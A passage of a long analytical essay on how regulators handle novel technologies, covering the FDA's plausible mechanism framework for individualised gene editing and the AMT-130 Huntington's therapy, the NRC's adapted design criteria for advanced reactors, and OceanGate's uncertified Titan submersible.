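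This is encouraging, but it would not meet the standard for selling a drug. The paper covers only seven weeks after the first infusion. KJ's doctors thought a liver biopsy too dangerous, so nobody knows what share of his cells the treatment corrected. The doctors who raised his dietary protein and lowered his medication also knew he had been treated, which could have influenced their decisions. Their hopes were less likely to affect his blood ammonia, and his infections did test the treatment. But KJ's survival is weak evidence by itself, because half of such babies survive infancy and he had already reached seven months.

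### The plausible mechanism framework

In November 2025, the FDA's commissioner, Marty Makary, and Vinay Prasad, who ran its centre for vaccines and gene therapies, proposed a way to approve such treatments for sale. They called it the "plausible mechanism pathway" in the *New England Journal of Medicine*, according to King & Spalding's *FDA Leaders Propose New “Plausible Mechanism Pathway”* (2025). AABB's *FDA Leaders Propose New Regulatory Pathway for Bespoke Therapies* (2025) reports that they illustrated it with the case of a newborn with CPS1 deficiency.

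The agency followed the article with draft guidance on 23 February 2026, FDA's *Considerations for the use of the Plausible Mechanism Framework* (2026). It is for severe genetic diseases in which a randomised trial is usually not feasible. The legal standard of substantial evidence stays the same, and the draft describes a different way to meet it. The framework has five elements, and each one does part of the work of a controlled trial:

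1. **A known cause.** The company must identify a specific fault with a clear connection to the disease. This helps to rule out chance, because an improvement that somebody predicted from the biology is less likely to be a coincidence. It can't show that correcting the fault will help a patient whose organs it has already damaged.
2. **A treatment aimed at that cause.** The therapy must act on the fault or on something close to it. This makes it easier to attribute an improvement to the drug instead of to the patient's other care. It provides no information about side effects.
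3. **A well-understood natural history.** The company must know how the disease develops in untreated patients. Their records stand in for the comparison group and help to separate the drug's effect from natural recovery. They can't do what random assignment does, since earlier patients may have had worse hospital care or a more severe form of the disease.
4. **Confirmation that the drug reached its target.** If a patient improves but has no corrected cells, something else probably caused the improvement. But a successful edit is not a health benefit. This element can also be hard to satisfy directly, as it was with KJ's liver.
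5. **Better health.** The patient's symptoms or the course of the disease must improve. This guards against approving a drug that corrects a molecule and does nothing for the person. Without blinding, though, it leaves room for hope to colour the results, so the FDA wants companies to fix their measurements and analysis in advance.

The FDA adds that the results must be robust enough to exclude chance, but it doesn't say how many patients that requires. A number is difficult to set because it depends on the proportion of untreated patients who would do equally well. If that proportion is p, the probability that all n treated patients do well with a useless drug is pⁿ. For three patients, that is 1 in 1,000 if p is 0.1, but 1 in 8 if p is 0.5. The strength of a very small study therefore depends heavily on how well p is known from the disease's natural history.

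Selection is also a problem. Suppose 20 hospitals each treat one child with a useless drug, and p is again 0.1. On average, two of the children will do well, and those two are the most likely to appear in medical journals. A regulator needs to know about the other 18 too. The draft encourages companies to share data but doesn't require it, which seems too weak given how much each case would count.

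The February draft also changes the role of the first study in people. Drug development ordinarily starts with a small safety study and tests effectiveness later. For a treatment like KJ's, the FDA expects the first study to provide the main evidence for approval as well. It therefore wants the company to explain why a randomised trial is not feasible and to start recording the patient's condition as soon as it identifies the patient. The company can then use the months spent designing and making the drug to establish a baseline, although a baby's condition may change quickly even without treatment.

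The agency "anticipates" that one such study, with confirmatory evidence from the laboratory or clinic, could be enough for approval. In 1997, Congress had allowed approval based on one trial with confirmatory evidence, but companies commonly ran two. According to Arnold & Porter's *FDA Advances a Plausible Mechanism Framework for Rare Disease Drug Development* (2026), Makary and Prasad wrote the week before the draft came out that one trial would be the default even for common diseases.

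Only a few people will have taken the drug when the FDA approves it, so the agency will probably require the company to keep collecting safety data afterwards. The FDA also accepts more risk when the disease is more severe. In one of the draft's examples, doctors might continue treating a patient with a fairly serious liver injury if the disease is rapidly fatal, the patient is benefiting and the injury is easy to manage.

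### Using one edit as evidence for another

The framework would have limited commercial value if every child's treatment needed its own application. But much of KJ's treatment is not specific to his mutation. To treat another child with a different error in the same gene, a team might keep the fatty particles and the editor and replace only the guide RNA.

In the February draft, the FDA proposes to let a company put several such versions in one application if they correct the gene in the same way, for example by restoring its normal sequence. The company would test some versions in patients. To add a version for a mutation that the trial did not include, it would need to show in the laboratory that the new guide edits the right place and check for edits elsewhere. It could also reuse much of its manufacturing data.

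This is a reasonable division, because the new tests deal with the part that has changed. The 787's battery shows the risk of relying on old data for a changed part, since its estimated failure rate came from industrial cells. The weak point in gene editing is predicting results in patients from tests in cells. A guide that works well in a dish may correct fewer cells in a liver, and a child with a more severe mutation may need more of them corrected. The FDA therefore asks for data supporting the dose of each version, but only treatment will show whether the dose was right.

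Transferring evidence from one gene to another requires more assumptions. The particles may still reach the liver and the editor may still work, but the new disease has its own natural history and may require a different share of corrected cells. According to JD Supra's *FDA Leadership Outlines "Plausible Mechanism" Pathway for Bespoke Therapies*, the November article allows success in several patients to support approval of a platform, whose data could then support treatments for other mutations. The February draft is more specific about different mutations within one gene. It is also open to "umbrella" trials, which test several treatments for different genetic causes of the same disease. KJ's doctors had already announced plans for a new type of trial to reach patients with other rare diseases (CHOP's *Researchers Behind Personalized CRISPR Therapy*, 2025).

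The FDA added detail to the scheme in June 2026, when it published *Leveraging Prior Knowledge in the Development of Human Gene Therapy Products*, a draft on reusing earlier data. A company can refer the agency to another developer's files if it has a letter of authorisation. When the company applies to sell the product, however, it must submit the manufacturing information itself, because the FDA expects it to have "direct control over the manufacturing process", as AGG's *You Can't Call It Cheatin'* explains. That could be difficult for a hospital team that relies on suppliers.

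Another draft followed on 27 October. It covers several versions of a product developed under one investigational application (RAPS's *FDA issues draft guidance on individualized gene editing products*). It also sets out an approval framework for subsets of patients with the same disease, as Jensen (2026) reports in *FDA unveils guidance for ‘plug and play’ gene therapies*. The company would describe in advance the permitted range of variation, which the FDA calls an "individualized feature space". According to Nexithon Technologies' *The FDA's Feature Space Turns Gene Editing Into a Platform Business* (2026), each version has until now needed its own development programme, clinical evidence and licence application.

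Beam Therapeutics, a gene-editing company, expects that once it has a licence for the platform, a new version will need about 10 percent of the work of a full application. Nexithon Technologies points out that investors accepted the company's forecast before any added version had passed review. FDA's *Individualized Human Genome Editing Products* (2026) was open for public comment until 27 November, so the text may still change.

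### Edits in the wrong place

Changing the guide RNA also changes where the editor may edit the wrong DNA. A guide recognises about 20 letters of DNA. There are about a trillion (4²⁰) possible sequences of that length and roughly 6 billion positions in the human genome, counting both strands, so an accidental exact match is unlikely. But editors tolerate some mismatches. In a random genome, about 170 places would differ from the target by exactly three letters, and around ten of those would also lie next to the short marker that the editor needs. The real genome is far from random and has many repeated and related sequences, so researchers have to search it for each guide.

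In April 2026, the FDA issued a draft, *Safety Assessment of Genome Editing in Human Gene Therapy Products*, on detecting rare errors with methods that read very large numbers of DNA fragments. It covers edits at unintended sites and damage to chromosomes, such as pieces of two chromosomes joining together. According to BioSpace's *FDA Bolsters Bespoke Therapy Framework With New Draft Safety Guidelines*, the draft applies both to cells edited outside the body and to treatments like KJ's, and the results can support first use in patients as well as final approval.

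The April draft also covers unintended editing sites that exist only in some people because of their genetic variants. A team treating one child can check that child's genome for these sites, but a company selling a treatment to many patients has to allow for variants in people it has never tested.

The FDA presented the draft as part of its framework for individualised therapies. Standard methods should help, because a company that adds a version on laboratory evidence alone relies on laboratory tests to find any new danger. These tests can't establish what a rare unintended edit will do over a lifetime. An edit in an unimportant stretch of DNA may never matter, while one that disables a cancer-preventing gene could take years to cause harm. The February draft therefore says the FDA may require long-term follow-up of people who receive gene editing.

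### Objections to the framework

BioCentury's *Makary’s plausible mechanism pathway praised as positive step, criticized for vagueness* (2025) reported that rare-disease advocates welcomed the November article but critics found it vague. The February draft gives developers much more detail about laboratory tests and study design. It doesn't specify how many patients a company needs or how much they have to improve, and it refers questions about particular diseases to the agency's review divisions. Some of this uncertainty is unavoidable, since the right number of patients depends on the disease, but it means that two divisions could ask for different amounts of evidence.

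The FDA received 154 comments on the draft. Companies asked for more detail on manufacturing and on how the framework fits with the agency's other programmes, and several groups asked for it to be extended beyond ultra-rare diseases, according to RAPS's *Pharma industry wants clarity on plausible mechanism program*. The June and October drafts dealt with some of the manufacturing questions, at least for gene editing.

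Patient groups objected most seriously to the requirement for a well-characterised natural history. *US FDA's Plausible Mechanism Framework May Exclude Patients It Aims To Help*, from Friends of Cancer Research, argues that the requirement could exclude many rare diseases, because the rarest are often the least studied. This is true, but the requirement is hard to give up because, in a study with no comparison group, the natural history is the main protection against mistaking ordinary variation for a cure.

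The conflict is smaller for some patients. A child's mutation can be unique even when doctors know the disease well, as with KJ, because many different mutations disable the same enzyme. The FDA also says that general knowledge of the disease or the patient's own earlier condition may be enough of a comparison when an effect is dramatic, rapid and unlikely to have happened spontaneously. The hardest case is a new disease that progresses slowly and unpredictably, and the framework is of little use to patients who have one.

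The groups also feared that the FDA would accept only dramatic improvements and exclude drugs that merely slow a disease. Under the February draft, stabilisation and slower decline do count as benefits, but companies will probably need "robust natural history data" to demonstrate them. Makary defended the framework as a way to "remove barriers and exercise regulatory flexibility" (quoted in Pharmaceutical Commerce, 2026). The agency maintained that small studies must still rule out chance.

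### The Huntington's therapy

At the time, the FDA was less flexible about AMT-130, a gene therapy for Huntington's disease, which is an inherited, fatal brain disorder that develops over many years. Surgeons deliver the therapy into the brain once, and it reduces production of the harmful protein. AMT-130 is meant for many patients rather than one, but its developer, the Dutch-American company uniQure, relied on the same substitute for a control group as the plausible mechanism framework does.

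The company did run a small randomised study in the United States, in which 16 patients received the drug and 10 had a sham operation (uniQure, 2026). Four of the sham group then received the drug after about a year, which weakened the comparison just as it might have become informative, since the disease progresses slowly. A European study of 13 patients had no sham group. To measure the effect over three years, uniQure compared treated patients with people in Enroll-HD, a registry that follows patients as their disease progresses.

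The company chose the comparison patients by *propensity-score matching*. Statisticians use measured characteristics, such as age and symptoms, to estimate each person's probability of being in the treated group, then compare people with similar scores. This balances the measured characteristics but can't balance unmeasured ones, such as differences between people who volunteer for brain surgery and people who don't. It also doesn't account for the placebo effect of an operation.

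In December 2024, uniQure announced that the FDA had agreed this kind of comparison could be the main basis for *accelerated approval*, which lets the agency accept an early sign that is reasonably likely to predict a benefit. The company must then confirm the benefit later. In September 2025, uniQure reported that high-dose patients had declined 75 percent less over three years than the matched patients, though only 12 high-dose patients had been followed that long. In November, after meeting with the FDA, the company said the agency no longer agreed that the comparison could provide the main evidence.

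The FDA's position is defensible. Even when a company and the agency have agreed on a plan, the data may be less convincing than either expected, and the FDA's reviewers have to judge the data. Huntington's also progresses slowly and differently between patients, and the February draft calls for especially good evidence on natural history in such cases. One senior FDA official went further and called the treatment a "failed product", according to Nexithon Technologies' *uniQure's Huntington's Gene Therapy Reaches the FDA on a Missed Endpoint* (2026). But if the FDA thought an external comparison was unsuitable for this disease, it could have said so in 2024, before uniQure spent another year relying on it.

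The agency changed its position again in June 2026, after both Makary and Prasad had left. It told uniQure that the three-year analysis would be acceptable for an accelerated application (Boggs, *Flexibility restored?*). Some analysts took this as a sign that the new leaders might be more flexible (Bell, 2026, *UniQure to file gene therapy for approval, reflecting major shifts at FDA*).

uniQure had announced the three-year results the previous September, so new clinical evidence doesn't easily explain the second change. The FDA went from judging the same evidence inadequate to judging it acceptable in about seven months. The change of leadership is a more likely explanation, though the agency's internal deliberations are not public and its staff may have had other reasons. In Milwaukee, by contrast, the city continued to support the timber tower after a change of commissioner because the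 new commissioner also liked it.

The company applied for FDA approval in September, after an "unusually turbulent year" (Jensen, 2026, *UniQure, after setbacks, seeks FDA approval of Huntington’s gene therapy*). Later that month, its four-year analysis missed its main goal, and its shares fell 41 percent in a day, according to Nexithon Technologies. The missed goal gives some support to the officials who had doubted the three-year comparison, although a small study can easily miss a real effect.

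The FDA nevertheless accepted the application on 2 November and granted it priority review. Acceptance means only that the application was complete enough to examine. HDBuzz's *FDA sets May 2027 decision date on AMT-130 gene therapy for HD* emphasises that the agency has not approved the drug. The FDA plans to decide by 1 May 2027 and has tentatively decided to consult an advisory committee first, according to secwatch.observer's *FDA accepts uniQure's Huntington's gene therapy BLA, grants Priority Review* (2026).

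The company and the FDA have also agreed on a larger study to confirm the benefit. About 200 patients will be randomly assigned, two to the drug for every one to standard care, and researchers will measure how well they manage everyday life after three years. Random assignment will remove the main weakness of the registry comparison. But because the control group will get standard care, patients will know whether they had the operation, and hope may still affect the results. The company planned to start screening American patients by the end of 2026, so the FDA will have to decide years before the results are available.

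## Reactors not cooled by water: design criteria rewritten by purpose

The FDA left its review divisions to decide how much evidence to require for each disease. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses reactors in the United States, tried to settle more in advance. In 2018, it published a guide that reworded its design rules for water-cooled reactors, one by one, for other kinds of reactor, with the NRC's reasons beside the new text.

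The rules are the General Design Criteria, in Appendix A to part 50 of the NRC's regulations. The NRC's predecessor, the Atomic Energy Commission, adopted them in 1971 for the water-cooled reactors it was then licensing. In these reactors, water under high pressure carries heat away from the fuel. If a large pipe breaks, the water escapes as steam. The fuel keeps producing heat from radioactive decay after the chain reaction stops, so without water it can burst its metal cladding and release radioactive material. Many of the criteria guard against this accident by requiring spare water, emergency cooling and a strong building to contain any release.

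Other coolants bring different dangers:

- **Helium.** The modular gas-cooled reactor has ceramic-coated fuel particles that tolerate very high temperatures, and a core that produces little heat for its size. After an accident, the heat can escape through the wall of the reactor vessel, whether or not any helium is left.
- **Sodium.** This liquid metal can cool a reactor at low pressure, so it doesn't flash into steam when a pipe breaks. But it burns in air and reacts violently with water.
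- **Molten salt.** In some designs the fuel is dissolved in the salt, so a limit on damage to solid fuel has nothing to apply to.

Legally, the criteria are minimum requirements for water-cooled reactors and only guidance for other types. Every applicant submits "principal design criteria" for its own plant, and the designer of a gas-cooled reactor can write new ones without asking for an exemption. But the designer must justify leaving out an old criterion, and before 2018 there was little published guidance on what justification the staff would accept.

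### The reasons beside the rules

The NRC and the Department of Energy began the project in 2013. The Department's team studied six types of reactor and proposed new criteria in December 2014. NRC staff questioned the team, wrote their own version and released two drafts, which drew a total of more than 470 comments. In 2018 the NRC published Regulatory Guide 1.232, *Guidance for Developing Principal Design Criteria for Non-Light-Water Reactors*, which starts from the assumption that the "underlying safety objectives" of the old criteria still apply.

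The guide has one general set of criteria for all six types and separate sets for sodium-cooled and modular gas-cooled reactors. In the general set, the staff kept 15 of the 55 original criteria unchanged, reworded 39 and merged one into another. For the modular gas-cooled reactor, they found that 16 did not apply.

| Criterion | For water-cooled reactors | Purpose | Restated for other reactors |
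|---|---|---|---|
| 17: electric power | A supply on the site and another from the grid | Run any safety equipment that needs electricity | A supply on the site and a second source of the designer's choice. If accidents require no power, the design must still supply functions such as monitoring and emergency lighting. |
| 26: control of the chain reaction | Two systems, one of which uses control rods | Stop the reaction before it damages the barriers that hold in radioactive material | At least two "means", which need not include control rods |
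| 33: replacing lost coolant | A system that makes up for small leaks | Keep the fuel within its design limits | A system "as necessary". The modular gas-cooled reactor needs none. |

In each case the staff dropped a method and kept the result it was meant to achieve. Criterion 26 also shows how a time limit can depend on the type of reactor. The staff had interpreted the original as requiring control rods to shut a reactor down within seconds. Another kind of reactor may heat up more slowly, so the new text allows a slower shutdown, provided that the barriers stay within their limits.

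The same reasoning led the staff to add requirements. A sodium-cooled reactor keeps a layer of gas above the sodium to protect it from chemical reactions. The old criterion on leaks concerns lost coolant, but a leak in this reactor might let out the gas instead, so the staff wrote a new criterion for maintaining the gas layer. They also considered gas-cooled designs with a high-speed turbine inside the boundary that holds the helium. If the turbine broke up, the pieces could rupture the boundary, so the reworded criterion on flying debris covers debris from inside as well as outside.

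An engineer who knew the physics could have predicted most of these changes. The guide explains individual changes of wording, which makes it more useful to a designer than the general statement of basis and purpose that accompanies a federal rule. The designer can see which reasons apply to a new reactor. For example, the NRC says that a reactor combining molten-salt coolant with the coated fuel particles of a gas-cooled reactor could borrow criteria from the gas-cooled set.

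In the guide, the staff described the new criteria as their views on how the old ones could be interpreted, not as "final or binding". Designers of reactors with liquid fuel might have to write some criteria from scratch. A few ideas also needed a decision from the commissioners, the presidential appointees who set the agency's policy.

### Containment without a leak-tight building

One of those ideas was to do without the familiar containment building. Criterion 16 requires an "essentially leak-tight barrier" around the reactor. The purpose of the barrier is to limit the radiation dose to people nearby after an accident. For a water-cooled reactor, engineers calculate that dose and set the permitted leakage so that the dose stays below a reference value. A design might limit the dose in some other way.

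A *functional containment* is a barrier, or several barriers together, that adequately limits the release of radioactive material to the environment. In a modular gas-cooled reactor, the main barrier is the coating on each fuel particle. Suppose an accident in a water-cooled reactor frees half of some radioactive substance from the fuel, and the building lets out one part in 1,000 of that. The total release is 0.05 percent of the substance. If a gas-cooled reactor's fuel particles let out only one part in 10,000, the release is 0.01 percent even with no other barrier.

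But the second design depends almost entirely on how little the particles leak. If they leaked ten times more than expected, the release would be 0.1 percent, twice that of the water-cooled reactor. The staff had recognised this by 2014, when they told the Department of Energy that the particles' performance would have to be demonstrated "with a high degree of certainty". Boeing had lacked that kind of evidence for its battery.

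The staff also noticed that a conventional containment building, besides limiting radioactive releases, protects the reactor from floods, aircraft and flying debris. A designer who thought only about releases could remove the building and unintentionally lose that protection. For the modular gas-cooled reactor, the staff dropped the criteria for pressure-retaining containments and wrote separate ones for the reactor building.

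The guide left open how to decide what each barrier must achieve. The staff proposed a method five months later in a paper to the commissioners, the NRC's *Functional Containment Performance Criteria for Non-Light-Water-Reactors* (2018). It has four steps:

1. The designer identifies the events that could happen at the plant and sorts them by how often they are likely to occur.
2. Each category has a limit on the harm outside the plant, with stricter limits for more frequent events.
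3. The designer analyses each sequence of events to find out which barriers keep the plant within the limit.
4. Each barrier must then perform well enough for all the events in which the designer relies on it.

The building may be one of the barriers for some events but not for others. The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, independent experts who advise the commissioners, supported the method but warned that setting criteria for individual parts would not be easy. The commissioners approved the method in December 2018.

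That decision took 25 years. The commissioners said in 1993 that they were open to the idea. In 2003, they rejected the staff's recommendation on whether to require a pressure-retaining building, because they had too little information, and asked for performance standards instead. Throughout this period, a designer could know exactly what containment was for and still not know whether the NRC would license a reactor without a leak-tight building. The staff acknowledged in 2018 that uncertainty over this and other requirements was limiting designers' ability to assess safety features. It was sensible for the commissioners to wait, because the answer depended on fuel and designs that were still on paper, but no one could have learned when they would decide by reading the criteria more carefully.

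Kairos Power was the first to benefit. Its Hermes test reactor in Tennessee uses molten-salt coolant and coated particles, the combination the guide had mentioned, and relies on functional containment. The NRC issued a construction permit for it in December 2023.

### A reactor that might restart

The NRC had more trouble with a water-cooled reactor. NuScale Power's design uses small modules whose emergency cooling works without pumps or external power. The General Design Criteria are binding on water-cooled reactors, so NuScale had to comply with each one or justify an exemption. The designer of a sodium-cooled reactor had more legal freedom to adapt the criteria, even though that reactor differs more from those the criteria were written for.

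The difficulty arose because NuScale's simpler emergency cooling system adds no boron, which absorbs neutrons. Control rods also absorb neutrons and so stop the chain reaction, but the reaction can become easier to sustain as the water cools. Ordinary pressurised-water reactors deal with this by injecting water containing boron through the emergency cooling system. In NuScale's design, if one control rod stuck outside the core and the ordinary equipment for adding boron was unavailable, the reactor could become *critical* again after an accident, meaning that its chain reaction would sustain itself, and produce a low level of power.

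Criterion 27 requires a reactor's control systems, together with the absorber added by emergency cooling, to be capable of "reliably controlling reactivity changes" after an accident so that "the capability to cool the core is maintained". It doesn't explicitly require the reactor to stay shut down.

In its white paper *NuScale Reactivity Control Regulatory Compliance and Safety* (2016), NuScale Power argued from these words and the purpose they state. It reasoned that if the cooling system can remove all the heat, including the heat from a renewed chain reaction, the core can still be cooled and the design complies.

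The staff disagreed. The NRC's *NuScale Power Exemption Request from 10 CFR Part 50* (2018), another paper to the commissioners, explains their reasoning by tracing how the criterion was written. An early draft required control systems that could make the reactor subcritical and keep it there. Westinghouse, a reactor builder, objected that this would "arbitrarily rule out a short return to criticality". Some already licensed reactors would briefly return to power after a steam pipe broke, before boron shut them down for good. The Atomic Energy Commission removed the wording.

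This history supports both sides. The drafters deleted the requirement that NuScale was accused of breaking. But the complaint that prompted the deletion was about reactors that restarted for minutes and then stayed off, and nobody seems to have considered a lasting restart.

The staff's better argument came from the other rules. The criterion on removing leftover heat covers decay heat but not the heat of a continuing chain reaction, and a separate rule on emergency cooling is based on the same assumption. If criterion 27 allowed a reactor to restart and keep running, none of these rules would ensure that its cooling system was big enough. The staff also cited the NRC's record of approving only designs that could stay shut down using safety-related equipment. That record doesn't prove what the criterion means, because no earlier design had raised the question.

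NuScale applied for an exemption without conceding that it needed one. The staff said they could support it if the company showed three things:

- The fuel would stay within its design limits during a restart.
- No module was likely to restart in this way during its lifetime.
- The overall risk of a radioactive release would remain very low.

NuScale estimated the chance of a restart at less than one in a million per module each year. For a plant with 12 modules over 60 years, that is less than 0.1 percent (12 × 60 × 10⁻⁶ ≈ 0.0007). The advisory committee had asked the staff to judge the risk this way, for a whole plant rather than a single module.

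The NRC granted the exemption when it certified the design in January 2023. In practice, NuScale got much of what it wanted, because the main safety question was still whether the cooling system could handle a restart. But the staff's reading also required a check on how often a restart might happen, which NuScale's would not have.

Knowing the staff's view affected the paperwork more than the reactor. NuScale learned that view from a letter in September 2016, in time to include the exemption request in its application that December. Later designers can read it in Regulatory Guide 1.232, which cites the same letter. The guide's new criterion 26 incorporates criterion 27 and requires a means of shutting the reactor down after an accident and keeping it safely shut down.

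### What Oklo left out

Oklo's Aurora was a much smaller reactor, designed to produce about 1.5 megawatts of electricity. According to World Nuclear News' *NRC denies Oklo licence application*, it used heat pipes to carry heat from the core to a power system running on carbon dioxide. In March 2020, Oklo applied for a licence to build and operate it. The NRC rejected the application in January 2022 without deciding whether the reactor was safe.

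The NRC's *Denial of the Aurora Combined Operating License Application* (2022) identifies two main gaps in Oklo's application. The first concerned the "maximum credible accident", the worst accident that Oklo considered plausible. Oklo used its own method to choose this accident but didn't explain in enough detail how it had reached its results. The second concerned which equipment the NRC should class as safety-related, and therefore hold to the strictest standards. Oklo claimed that the Aurora needed no such equipment to control the chain reaction, remove heat or retain radioactive material, but the NRC staff could not follow how it had reached that conclusion.

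Either claim might have been true, since a very small reactor contains less radioactive material and produces less heat than a large one. But the rest of the review depended on them. Without knowing which accidents were possible, the staff could not tell which parts of the design mattered or how long the review would take.

The NRC was fairly flexible at first. It accepted an application that it knew had gaps, and created a two-step review in which Oklo would take about five months to fill them. The staff then held meetings, examined Oklo's internal documents and sent written questions. Oklo asked for a pause in December 2020 and submitted two general reports on its methods the following July. The staff found that the reports contained concepts instead of "repeatable methodologies" and listed eight areas that needed more information. Oklo revised the reports in October 2021, but the staff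 concluded that the new versions added nothing substantial.

Oklo's chief executive, Jacob DeWitte, complained about the NRC's communication, telling Morning Consult that the agency had signalled enthusiasm about the application at a meeting in November 2021. The outlet pointed out that the NRC's letters, which listed missing information, contradicted this. If DeWitte's account of the meeting is right, the officials' written questions were a better guide to their decision than their manner at the meeting.

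The denial letter is the NRC's account, and "sufficient" detail is partly a matter of judgement. Still, Oklo's problem was a lack of supporting reasoning, not a misunderstanding of a rule's purpose. The three safety functions were well known, and the company had taken part in a trial of an industry method for choosing which accidents to analyse and classifying equipment, a method the NRC endorsed in 2020. Oklo was free to use a different method, but then it had to supply the reasoning that the endorsed one would have provided.

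### Part 53 and the reforms of 2025

Regulatory Guide 1.232 adapted the old criteria but did not replace the regulations around them. Congress asked for a new framework in 2019, and the NRC approved the final rule, Part 53, on 25 March 2026, effective 29 April. Part 53 is open to any type of reactor, including molten-salt and gas-cooled designs, without the numerous exemptions that the older rules might require, according to Nuclear Engineering International (2026). It is optional, and the older routes remain available (Morgan Lewis, *NRC Launches Fresh Licensing Framework for New Reactors*, 2026). The NRC used the older rules to issue construction permits for Hermes and, in September 2024, for a molten-salt research reactor at Abilene Christian University.

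Perkins Coie's *NRC Proposes Accelerated Licensing Pathway for DOE and DOW Authorized Reactor Designs* explains that Part 53 requires an applicant to show that its design features meet "functional design criteria". This puts into a regulation what the 2018 guide did by interpretation. A reactor designer with no contacts at the agency can now use the published technical reasons to draft sensible criteria for most of a plant, much as an air taxi company can start from the FAA's standard criteria. Those reasons are less helpful for judging what evidence is enough. Nobody can specify in advance how much detail will make a new kind of accident analysis convincing, so the staff still have to decide that case by case.

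The NRC's practice is also changing quickly. In May 2025, President Trump ordered it to speed up licensing and carry out a "wholesale revision" of its regulations (quoted in K&L Gates, *Navigating Nuclear*, 2026). The largest proposal so far came out on 1 July 2026 and runs to 553 pages (Patel, *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul*, 2026). It covers almost every stage of a plant's life. The NRC expected to issue the final version in December (Marlin, *NRC shares more on reactor licensing proposed rule at virtual Q&A*, 2026).

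The first major change to the reactor rules completed under the order concerns the evidence companies can use to support a commercial application. Newsroom America's *NRC Finalizes Rule to Streamline Licensing* (2026) reports that this can include analyses and test data from demonstration reactors run under the Departments of Energy and War. Companies must identify any differences in design, site or hazards that could affect safety. This condition is sensible because predictions based on borrowed data were badly wrong about the 787's battery failures.

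In November 2026, the NRC also announced a narrower role for its advisory committee, which will concentrate on safety-significant issues, including "truly novel or noteworthy" technologies (Newsroom America, *NRC Streamlines Advisory Committee Role to Speed Advanced Nuclear Licensing*, 2026). A first-of-a-kind reactor should therefore still get an independent review, but a later design that looks similar may not. Somebody will have to judge whether the later design's differences are large enough to need one.

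## The Titan submersible: a novel design that avoided review

The designers in the earlier cases all took their work to a regulator, even if they disliked the answer, but OceanGate, a company in Everett, Washington, did not. From 2021, it took paying customers to the wreck of the Titanic in Titan, a submersible that no government or independent body had approved. On 18 June 2023, Titan imploded at a depth of about 3,350 metres, killing all five people on board, including Stockton Rush, the company's chief executive.

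Titan was 22 feet long. Its occupants sat in a carbon-fibre cylinder about 8 feet long, with walls 5 inches thick and a titanium dome at each end. Deep-diving submersibles normally have a spherical hull of steel or titanium, because a sphere spreads the water's pressure evenly. According to the U.S. Coast Guard's *Report of the Marine Board of Investigation* (2025), an engineer from the American Bureau of Shipping testified that the organisation had not seen cylindrical hulls used below 1,000 metres. But Titan's cylinder held five people, while a sphere typically holds three at most. Carbon fibre also made the vessel light, so OceanGate could transport it cheaply and launch it without a specially built ship.

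Carbon fibre had worked well in aircraft such as the Boeing 787, where cabin air pushes outwards and stretches the fuselage. But at the depth of the Titanic wreck, water pushes inwards on a hull at about 5,500 pounds per square inch. Carbon fibre had no established record under that kind of load, and it hardly bends before it breaks.

### Classification

A *classification society* is a private organisation that writes technical rules for vessels and checks that vessels meet them. It reviews the design, certifies the materials, watches the construction and testing, and inspects the vessel regularly once it is in service. Submersible owners usually seek its approval, partly because it reassures insurers and regulators. The American Bureau of Shipping has classed about 100 submersibles, including the first one OceanGate bought.

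Some countries, including the Bahamas and Japan, require submersibles to be in class, according to the Transportation Safety Board of Canada's *Marine transportation safety investigation report M23A0169*. The United States did not, but it required a Coast Guard certificate for any submersible carrying even one passenger for hire. OceanGate never applied for that certificate for Titan.

No major society had rules for a carbon-fibre hull under external pressure. But the American Society of Mechanical Engineers has a standard for pressure vessels that hold people, with an appendix on unusual materials. It calls for several tests, all in front of an independent witness:

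- Three full-size hulls must survive six times the maximum working pressure.
- A hull or model must survive 10,000 hours of continuous pressure, or a test at two or three times the working pressure instead.
- A full-size hull must go through repeated cycles of pressure. The number of dives allowed is half the number of cycles tested, minus 1,000.
- The hull that will carry people must withstand 1.5 times the working pressure for an hour.

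Under the third test, a company that wanted approval for 100 dives would have to run 2,200 cycles (2,200 / 2 − 1,000 = 100). The first test is also severe, because six times the working pressure of a vessel rated to 4,000 metres is more than twice the pressure at the bottom of the Mariana Trench. A small company could follow this route, but it would be slow and expensive.

### OceanGate's case against classification

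OceanGate meant to have Titan classed but dropped the plan in 2018. The following February, OceanGate (2019) gave two main reasons in a post called "Why Isn't Titan Classed?". The first was that rules lag behind new technology. The company wrote that innovation is by definition "outside of an already accepted system" (quoted in Outside magazine) and complained of a "multi-year approval cycle due to a lack of pre-existing standards" (quoted in the Washington Examiner). The second was that operators cause most accidents. Classification checks the vessel and not how people use it, so OceanGate considered its own procedures and safety culture more important.

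OceanGate's complaint about delay was fair. Joby's air taxi has been under review for eight years, and the NRC took 25 years to settle how a reactor could do without a leak-tight building. OceanGate could have made a stronger complaint, because Coast Guard policy limited certified passenger submersibles to 150 feet, roughly the greatest depth that emergency scuba divers can reach. Even a perfect hull would not have qualified for a trip to the Titanic. The Coast Guard's main guidance dated from 1993 and adapted rules written for surface vessels.

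But the lack of a standard did not make the hull safer. The FAA had no standard for a composite wing in a fuel fire either, but it required Boeing to match the protection that aluminium had given. OceanGate could have asked how metal hulls kept people safe over many dives, and then tested whether carbon fibre would do the same.

The argument about operators has a statistical flaw. If most commercial submersibles have been through classification, their accident record comes mostly from hulls that somebody had already checked. Mechanical failures may be rare because of those checks, so the record is a poor guide to the risk of an unchecked hull. And if operators do cause most accidents, that is a reason to inspect operations as well as hulls.

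OceanGate's own operations were not a good substitute for outside review. Rush once chose to secure the 3,500-pound forward dome with four bolts instead of 18 to save time. During a recovery in 2021, the bolts sheared and the dome fell off.

### Staying outside the rules

OceanGate's managers knew the passenger rules well. Under US law, a passenger for hire is someone who must pay to be on board. A vessel used only for research can carry scientists without meeting most of the passenger-vessel requirements. OceanGate obtained research status for its two earlier submersibles and called its paying customers "citizen scientists", then "mission specialists", a term from the space industry. The U.S. Coast Guard concluded that these customers were passengers for hire, whatever the company called them.

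OceanGate's co-founder noticed that local Coast Guard offices interpreted and applied the rules differently, and the company changed how it described its operations and where it carried them out. With Titan, it stopped seeking even research status. It did not register the vessel in any country, and it took customers to the wreck in international waters.

In 2017, an employee who served in the Coast Guard Reserve warned Rush that the planned Titanic dives would be illegal. The employee said Rush answered that he would register Titan in the Bahamas and stay outside the Coast Guard's jurisdiction. The Bahamian authorities wanted the vessel classed, and OceanGate dropped the plan to register there. Transport Canada, the Canadian regulator, knew that the uncertified vessel was operating out of St John's but did not oversee it, according to *Safety board report says Titan submersible operated with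 no federal oversight* (Smellie, 2026).

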